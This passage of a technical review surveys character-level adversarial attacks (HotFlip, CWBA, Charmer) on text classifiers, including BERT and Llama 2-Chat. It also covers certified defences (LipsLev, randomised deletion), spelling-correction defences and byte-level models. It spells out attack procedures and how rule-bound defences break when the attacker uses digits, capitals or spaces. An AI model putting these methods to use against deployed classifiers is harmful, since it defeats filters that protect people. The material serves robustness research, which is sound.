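
LipsLev finds G by multiplying together a limit for each layer. Between layers, the text is a sequence of vectors, so Levenshtein distance does not apply directly. LipsLev instead uses a generalisation in which inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the length of their difference.

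The embedding layer's limit is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. A convolutional layer's weights form one matrix for each character position that its filters cover, and the layer's limit is the sum of the sizes (norms) of these matrices. The limit is a sum because one changed letter affects the filters at several positions. ReLU and the final sum over positions never increase the distance. The last factor is the size of the difference between the output weights for the two classes.

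Suppose the embedding limit is 0.5, the filters cover three characters with matrix norms of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and the output factor is 1. Then G = 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.6. If the smallest margin is 1.5, the radius is ⌊1.5 / 0.6⌋ = 2. Two edits can lower the margin by at most 1.2, which leaves at least 0.3, but three could lower it by up to 1.8 and change the prediction.

In ordinary networks, G is far too large for certification. One sentiment classifier trained without constraints had a clean accuracy of 87.2% and a G of about 129, and LipsLev could certify none of the validation texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by the layer's limit during training, which keeps G at or below 1. This lowered the sentiment classifier's clean accuracy to 66.6% and allowed LipsLev to certify 7.2% of texts against one edit.

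High certified accuracy can be misleading if clean accuracy is poor. One classifier trained with a strong penalty on G instead reached 55.7% certified accuracy with 56.2% clean accuracy. It gave almost every text the same label, and a classifier that always gives the same label is perfectly robust because it ignores the text.

### What LipsLev proves about news items

The best LipsLev classifier had a clean accuracy of 74.80% on AG's News. The next table gives its accuracy against edits, measured on the first 1,000 test texts and averaged over three training runs. Charmer is a newer character-level attack than HotFlip.

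| Method | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer attack | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7.3 |
| Exhaustive search | 62.07% | too slow to run | 29.1 |
| Interval bounds | 29.10% | not applicable | 31.5 |
| LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.01 |

At distance 1, accuracy measured with Charmer was only 0.13 points higher than accuracy measured by exhaustive search, so a failed attack can be good evidence of safety against one edit if the attack is strong enough. LipsLev was about 3,000 times faster than exhaustive search, but it failed to certify about 37% of the texts that were correctly classified and had no harmful single edit. At distance 2, we know only that the true accuracy is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

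The interval method did worse here than in the 2019 experiment for two main reasons. First, it had to cover every insertion, deletion and replacement, which gave up to 85,686 versions of a text at distance 1, compared with 722 when only neighbouring keys were allowed. Second, Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't train the classifier to have narrow ranges, because the number of versions made such training impractical. The interval method also took slightly longer than exhaustive search, because it still had to run every version through the first layers.

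The interval method sometimes does better than LipsLev. On IMDB film reviews, it certified 61.5% accuracy at distance 1 for the classifier with the highest clean accuracy, while LipsLev certified 31.4%. LipsLev's best results were on fake and genuine news articles, where one classifier had a certified accuracy of 76% for two edits and 4% for ten.

Longer texts were easier to certify. On AG's News, texts certified for one edit averaged 259 characters, and the rest averaged 228. Exhaustive search showed the same pattern, so LipsLev's bound alone doesn't explain it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single edit usually changes the meaning of a long text less than that of a short one.

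Proofs that cover every edit also cover edits that change the right answer. One flip turns "not funny" into "now funny", and a sentiment classifier should change its prediction. If the classifier is certified to keep its correct negative prediction for "not funny" under any single flip, it must be wrong about "now funny". So 100% certified accuracy isn't always a sensible goal, though this matters less for news topics than for sentiment.

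### Certificates from random deletion

LipsLev and the interval method used in these experiments cover only certain convolutional networks, so neither can certify the CharCNN-LSTM from the HotFlip experiments. Randomised deletion works with any classifier, but it certifies a modified version of that classifier and allows a small chance of error. A separate group, led by Zhuoqun Huang at the University of Melbourne, introduced the method in *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023).

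The method makes many copies of the input and deletes each character from each copy with probability p. The base classifier labels every thinned copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. If μ is the share of copies that vote for this label, the certified radius in Levenshtein distance is

⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log p⌋

To see why, suppose an attacker replaces r characters. With probability pʳ, the method deletes all r of them, and the thinned copy is the same as one made from the original text. In the worst case, every other copy gets the wrong label, which lowers the winning share by at most 1 − pʳ. The prediction is safe as long as μ − (1 − pʳ) is above one half. The full proof also covers insertions and deletions.

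With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the formula gives 5.67, so the radius is 5. A unanimous vote raises it only to 6. A larger radius requires more deletion, which leaves the classifier less text to work with. There are too many possible thinned copies to test them all, so the method estimates μ from a few thousand random ones and uses a cautious lower limit. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

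The first tests were on malware, where files are so long that a detector can work with a tiny fraction of the bytes. With 99.5% of each file deleted, the detector still had a clean accuracy of 96.5% and a median certified radius of 137 bytes.

Short texts can't spare as many characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied randomised deletion to their AG's News classifier, removing 90% of characters, which leaves about 20 characters of a 200-character text. Clean accuracy fell from 74.80% to 48.20%, and certified accuracy at distance 1 was 4.60%, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev. But they seem not to have retrained their classifiers on thinned texts, and smoothing methods generally work poorly without such training. On sentiment, randomised deletion still certified 22.40% of texts, compared with 14.57% for LipsLev.

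Later versions delete whole words. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) used RoBERTa, a large pretrained language model, as the base classifier and trained it on texts with words missing. On AG's News, with 80% of the words deleted, clean accuracy was 93.33%, compared with 94.84% without deletion. The median certified radius was two words.

This radius counts words, so it isn't comparable with LipsLev's, which counts characters. As long as no edit adds or removes a space, a radius of two words covers any misspelling of any two words, however many letters the attacker changes, but it doesn't cover typos spread over three words. The original HotFlip attack on news items changed about eight characters in a text of 200, so it could easily exceed a radius of two words.

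A fixed deletion rate is also wasteful for long texts, which can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) raise the rate with length, so that the classifier sees roughly the same number of words from each text above a minimum length. On reviews, spam and unreliable news, this increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average over earlier methods and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. They acknowledge that edit distance only approximates similarity of meaning.

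*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) adapts the CERT-ED certificate in search of guarantees that need less computation. For an attacker who only inserts words, it uses the fact that deleting those words restores the original text. Its guarantees are marginal, which usually means they hold on average over inputs rather than for each text.

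## Are character-aware networks more fragile than word and subword models?

Most of the classifiers and translation models in the experiments so far process text character by character. Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that this makes them easier to fool than models that process whole words. The HotFlip paper supports this with a table of misspelled words, an argument about how crowded the network's vector space is, and an attack on a word-based classifier.

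### Neighbours, density and synonyms

To see what a single edit does to a word, Ebrahimi and colleagues took the misspelled word's vector after the CharCNN-LSTM's highway layers and looked up the vocabulary words with the most similar vectors. These are five of their eight examples:

| Edit | Nearest words |
|---|---|
| local → loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| past → pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
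| you → yoTu | Tutu, Hutu, Turku, Futurum |
| actor → actr | act, acting, actress, acts |
| ships → hips | dips, hops, lips, hits |

They conclude that one edit often makes a word more similar to other words than to its original. We can't tell how often from the table, because it includes only edited words whose five nearest neighbours exclude the original, and the paper doesn't report how many words they tried. "Loooook", which stayed close to "look" in Kim and colleagues' model, might not have been included. Some rows are also less worrying. A news classifier that treats "actr" like "acting" will probably still get the topic right, and "hips" is a real word that looks much like "lips".

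Ebrahimi and colleagues also make a more general argument about density. A character-aware network computes a vector for every string instead of mapping unfamiliar ones to "unknown", so its vector space is denser, and they argue that a small edit is therefore more likely to cause an error. They didn't measure density or test whether it predicts errors. Density alone also can't make a network fragile, because a network that placed every misspelling of "local" right next to "local" would have a very crowded space and still be robust. Robustness depends on how far the worst edit moves a word and whether the rest of the network is sensitive to the move. In a word-based model, almost any misspelling moves the word all the way to "unknown", which may be just as far.

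For the third piece of evidence, Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to a convolutional network that reads whole words and labels film review sentences from SST as positive or negative. The estimate works as before, except that each one-hot vector stands for a word. Since replacing "good" with "bad" should change the label, they allowed a replacement only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. The attack couldn't replace stop words (very common words such as "the") or swap one form of a word for another.

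With one or two word replacements, the attack succeeded on only 41 sentences, 2% of those that the classifier had labelled correctly. In two of the published examples, it made a negative review look positive to the classifier by replacing a mildly positive word with a stronger one, such as "good" with "terrific". Ebrahimi and colleagues consider successful attacks too rare to be much of a threat to word-based models.

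On news items, by contrast, the character attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the two experiments used different datasets, networks and budgets. The synonym rules probably matter a lot too. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) describes a word-replacement attack that used different rules and lowered BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8%. Success rates like this may depend more on the rules than on the model. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge individual replacements from four word-level attacks, and estimated that 96 to 99% of the attacks they analysed didn't preserve the meaning.

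The 2% figure may be fair for replacements that keep the meaning, but it measures only how hard it is to find a harmful synonym. An attacker can also misspell words in the input to a word-based model. Dropping one letter from "beautiful" turns it into the "unknown" token, and the classifier loses the most informative word in the sentence. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model on the same misspellings.

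### The same misspellings against four kinds of input

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) compared four classifiers on SST. Three were LSTMs that read each sentence in both directions. The first looked up a vector for each word, the second built the vector from the word's characters with another LSTM, and the third joined the two vectors. The fourth classifier was BERT, which reads word pieces, or subwords.

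The attacker could swap two adjacent letters, delete a letter, insert one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. To keep the text readable, the attacker did not change the first or last letter of any word, stop words, or words shorter than four letters. With one edit, the attacker tried every possibility, so the accuracies are exact. With two, it kept the most damaging first edit and then searched for a second, which can miss the most damaging pair. This table gives accuracy when the attacker may use any of the four types of edit. The last column is calculated from the second and third.

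| Input | Clean | One edit | Two edits | Correct sentences lost to one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 30% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 54% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 49% |

The character model was about twice as fragile as the word model, which supports Ebrahimi and colleagues. But BERT was nearly as fragile as the character model, so the weakness isn't limited to networks that read characters. The word model also lost a quarter of its correct answers to a single typo, compared with 2% in the synonym experiment.

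Pruthi and colleagues explain the ranking by how many choices the attacker has against each model. Against a word model, the attacker can mostly only choose which word to erase, because nearly all misspellings of "beautiful" become the same "unknown" symbol. The other models treat each misspelling as a separate input, so the attacker can pick the most damaging one.

The results for individual edits fit this explanation. "Beautiful" has only six swaps of adjacent inner letters but about 200 possible insertions. When only swaps were allowed, one edit made the word model lose 19% of its correct answers and the character model 24%. When only insertions were allowed, the losses were 24% and 52%. BERT's loss rose from 29% with swaps to 49% with insertions. The character model's disadvantage therefore seems to grow with the number of available misspellings. HotFlip's attacker can use any of 96 characters,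 and so has far more misspellings to choose from than the attacker in this test.

The character model was a weak example of its kind, though. It was a small LSTM, not a CharCNN-LSTM, and its clean accuracy was nine points below the word model's, so many of its correct predictions may have had narrow margins. Low clean accuracy can't explain BERT's result, since BERT had the highest clean accuracy.

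An earlier paper, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), introduced DeepWordBug, which queries the model to find the most important words and then misspells them. With up to 30 edits per text, it defeated both a word-based LSTM and a character-based convolutional network, so the comparison allowed too many edits to show which model was more fragile.

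### Why the flip estimate fails for word pieces

Pruthi and colleagues tried every single edit on all four models because they wanted to measure the worst case rather than build a fast attack. HotFlip's shortcut wouldn't have worked on BERT anyway, because it represents an edit as a change at known positions in the input. In a character-based model, for example, changing the t in "boston" to an f changes only that letter's one-hot vector.

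BERT's input comes from a tokenizer, a program that splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, point out that the tokenizer keeps "boston" whole but splits "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on". Changing one letter therefore replaces one one-hot vector with three and moves every later piece in the text two places to the right.

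The chain rule can't pass through the tokenizer, so the subword pieces have gradients but the letters don't. Moving the 1 within the vector for "boston" can only replace it with another single piece, never with three. An attacker could try to represent the resulting shift in later pieces as a long series of flips, as HotFlip does for insertions. But while the padding after each word absorbs the shift in the CharCNN-LSTM, in a subword model it would run to the end of the text, and the errors in the estimate would add up over every piece along the way.

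The gradient can still help choose among ready-made misspellings, as it does in Cohen and colleagues' training method. But they found that many misspellings move a sentence's embedding far from the original, while most word replacements keep it close. The gradient gives only a first-order estimate, which is least reliable over long distances.

### CWBA: gradients over word pieces

Liu and colleagues developed an attack called CWBA that replaces word pieces instead of letters, so that a new spelling results. It works in four steps:

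1. It ranks the words by the size of the gradient and selects the most important ones, between 2 and 15 for a classification task.
2. It splits each selected word into at least three pieces, even if the tokenizer would have kept it whole. "Dallas" becomes "da", "ll" and "as".
3. It looks for a new middle piece and keeps the first and last. Replacing "ll" with "11" gives "da11as".
4. It joins the pieces and runs the model on the new text.

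In the third step, CWBA gives every piece in the vocabulary a probability and feeds the model the weighted average of their embeddings. This average can change gradually, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the probabilities, over up to 300 steps. The loss to minimise is

L = L_adv + 0.1 · L_vis + 2 · L_len

where L_adv is high while the model still favours the correct class, L_vis compares images of the old and new pieces in the Helvetica typeface, and L_len penalises a change in length. Because a weighted average of pieces isn't text, L_adv also includes the loss for the single most probable piece. Liu and colleagues define the task as fooling the model within a maximum edit distance, but these penalties only discourage large changes and don't enforce a limit.

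The tokenizer may not split the new text into the pieces that CWBA chose. For example, it splits "boslon", which CWBA built from "bo", "sl" and "on", into "bos" and "lon". This happened to 31.2% of the attacked words, but Liu and colleagues found that it made only 3% of attacks fail.

On AG's News, CWBA lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%, with a mean edit distance of 17.3. Choosing the words at random instead of by gradient left accuracy at 54.2%, so much of the gradient's value was in choosing which words to change. The edits were heavy enough to lower human judges' accuracy too, from 90.3% on the original news items to 80.8% on the attacked ones, a far larger drop than the 1.78 points in the HotFlip reader study.

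### Charmer: queries instead of gradients

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents Charmer, an attack that needs only the model's output scores, not its gradients. It therefore works on any classifier, whether the classifier takes characters, words or subwords as input.

Charmer first adds empty slots before, between and after the characters, so that "Hello" becomes `_H_e_l_l_o_`. Each single-character edit then changes one slot. Filling an empty slot inserts a character, emptying a full one deletes a character, and changing the character in a full one is a flip. A text of 200 characters has 401 slots.

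Testing every character in every slot would take too long, so Charmer puts a space in each slot in turn (or removes the space if there is one) and keeps the 20 slots where this raises the loss most. It then tries the whole alphabet in those slots, makes the edit with the highest true loss, and repeats until the model misclassifies the text or it reaches the edit limit. With 96 characters, each edit to a 200-character text takes 401 runs of the model to choose the slots and 1,940 to choose the edit. A faster version keeps only one slot.

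Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran several character-level attacks on a BERT classifier for AG's News, with a budget of 20 edits for Charmer:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean Levenshtein distance | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.8 |
| CWBA | 86.72% | 15.71 | 174.2 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.02% | 6.25 | 49.5 |
| Charmer, one slot | 95.86% | 4.85 | 3.1 |
| Charmer | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.7 |

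CWBA did worse here than in Liu and colleagues' test, where the drop in accuracy corresponds to a success rate of about 97%. The two groups may have used different copies of BERT and different news items. Even by Liu and colleagues' figures, CWBA changes over four times as many characters as Charmer.

CWBA also lacks HotFlip's speed. It needs hundreds of gradient steps to find a few replacement pieces, and in this test it took 20 times as long as Charmer. The gradient therefore seems much less useful for misspelling a subword model's input than a character model's.

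Charmer fooled BERT with an average of 3.68 edits, while HotFlip changed about eight characters in a 200-character news item to fool the CharCNN-LSTM. This doesn't prove that BERT is more fragile, because the attacks differ. Charmer tests its edits on the real model, whereas HotFlip relies on estimates that miss many effective flips, and HotFlip's vocabulary rule also barred edits that Charmer may make. Running Charmer on both models under the same rules would give a fairer comparison. Still, the BERT result shows that switching from characters to word pieces doesn't protect a classifier.

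Llama 2-Chat, a much larger language model with seven billion parameters, was also vulnerable. The faster version of Charmer succeeded against it on 95.47% of SST sentences, with a mean edit distance of 2.55.

### Spelling correction as a defence

If misspellings cause errors by giving the model new inputs, one remedy is to turn them back into known words first. Pruthi and colleagues do this with a word recogniser placed in front of the classifier. It describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, and an LSTM predicts the intended word from that description and the surrounding words. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same description, so swapping inner letters has no effect.

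The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and needs a fallback for words that it can't identify. Pruthi and colleagues tried passing the word through unchanged, asking a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, and replacing the word with a neutral one such as "a". They also measured sensitivity, the number of different inputs that a set of misspellings produces for the classifier, divided by the number of misspellings. If 200 misspellings all became "a", the sensitivity would be 1/200. These are the results with BERT, which had an accuracy of 45.8% under one edit without a defence:

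| Fallback | Words recognised wrongly | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% |
| Second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% |

The neutral word gave the best protection even though it produced the most recognition errors. This is good evidence for the explanation based on the attacker's choices, because the defence works by removing those choices, even though it loses some words.

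Adversarial training helped much less in this test, raising BERT's accuracy under one edit from 45.8% to 47.0%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had more success using Charmer as the training attack. Their training lowered the success rate of one-edit attacks on SST from 64.02% to 20.34%, though clean accuracy fell from 92.43% to 87.20%. The two groups used different training methods, so the stronger attack may not be the only reason for the larger improvement.

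*Robust Encodings* (2020) goes further in limiting an attacker's choices. It groups words into clusters and gives the classifier only the cluster, so many misspellings of a word produce the same input.

Both defences had worked against an attacker who follows strict rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested them with Charmer on SST, allowing up to ten edits, and then removed the rules one at a time. The table gives Charmer's success rate.

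| Rule lifted | Against the word recogniser | Against *Robust Encodings* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Leave words under four characters alone | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Edit each word only once | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Keep the last character | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Keep the first character | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

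Letting the attacker use digits, punctuation, capitals and spaces as well as lowercase letters raises the success rate against *Robust Encodings* from 0.96% to 98.09%. Spaces may be especially harmful because both defences process one word at a time, so "beau tiful" becomes two strings that aren't words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that real attackers do add and remove spaces.

The rules are justified because readers rely heavily on the first and last letters of a word. Without the rule about first letters, an attacker could turn "funny" into "bunny", and the classifier's changed prediction would be correct. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that it is acceptable for one word to lose its meaning if the sentence keeps its own, but one word can determine the sentiment of a short film review. The 98.09% figure is harder to dismiss because the other four rules still applied. The attacker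 made at most one edit per word, away from its ends, and most people can read "beau tiful" or "beaut1ful".

Clean accuracy was 83.94% with *Robust Encodings* and 92.43% with no defence, a large loss for protection that depends on the attacker's choice of characters.

### Byte-level models

Some recent language models, like Perspective's Charformer, read bytes instead of using a tokenizer, and their developers often give robustness to misspellings as a reason. Adding character information to a subword model also seems to help. *CharBERT* (2020) does this and loses less accuracy than BERT on text with deleted, inserted, swapped and mistyped letters.

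The evidence on byte-level models comes from noise that nobody chose to fool them. Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021), in *ByT5*, trained a standard transformer on bytes and found it significantly more robust to noise than its token-based counterpart. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes a model with eight billion parameters that groups bytes into patches of varying length, with more patches where the next byte is hard to predict. Its developers tested it on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, with five kinds of noise:

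- deleting 10% of the characters at random
- repeating 20% of the characters up to four times
- changing letters to upper or lower case at random
- putting the whole text in capitals
- putting it in capitals with a space after each character

| Model | Training text | Clean | Average with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (word pieces) | 1 trillion tokens | 79.1% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (word pieces) | 16 trillion tokens | 80.7% | 64.3% |
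| Byte Latent Transformer | 1 trillion tokens | 80.6% | 65.1% |

The paper's table gives the byte model's average as 64.3%, but the model's five scores average 65.1%, which fits the eight-point advantage over Llama 3 reported in the text. With the same amount of training text, reading bytes clearly helps. But Llama 3.1 comes within a point of the byte model, so a subword model can be nearly as robust to noise if it is trained on far more data.

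Later work has mostly repeated this test. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduces H-Net, which learns where to divide bytes into chunks. Trained only on clean text, a version of H-Net averaged 38.6% on noisy HellaSwag, compared with 32.3% for a token-based transformer. The paper calls the noisy texts "adversarial text inputs", but they follow the same recipe as before and were not optimised against the model. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) uses the five kinds of noise to check whether an H-Net trained to imitate a token-based model is still robust. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), the gap is small. The new byte-level model averaged 29.00% and a transformer averaged 27.73%, on a test where guessing gives 25%.

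Two studies used other kinds of noise. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) scrambled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word. It also put the prompt in capitals, and a token-based model then lost three times as much accuracy as a model that builds words from bytes. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tested models on programming tasks. The byte-level model solved fewer of the original tasks than the token-based models but held up better when the tasks were altered, mainly because changes to spaces and indentation hardly affected it. Changes to code syntax hurt all the models badly.

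A search of the research literature turned up no gradient-guided or other worst-case test of a byte-level language model, though one may exist. Good results on random noise are a poor substitute for such a test. Like the character model in Pruthi and colleagues' comparison, a byte-level model treats every spelling as a separate input, so it could resist ordinary typos well and still be easy to attack by searching for the worst spelling. However, byte-level models are far larger than the small LSTM in that comparison and were trained on far more misspelled text, which may have taught them to treat most spellings of a word alike.

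HotFlip would be easy to apply to ByT5 because each byte has its own fixed place in the input. It would be harder to apply to the Byte Latent Transformer, which looks up embeddings for sequences of three to eight bytes as well as for each byte. One flip can change as many as 33 of those sequences. The gradient for a single byte doesn't cover these lookups, so an attacker would have to work out the new embeddings for each candidate flip. A flip can also move the boundaries between patches, much as a misspelling changes how a tokenizer splits a word. Charmer avoids both difficulties because it needs only the model's scores.
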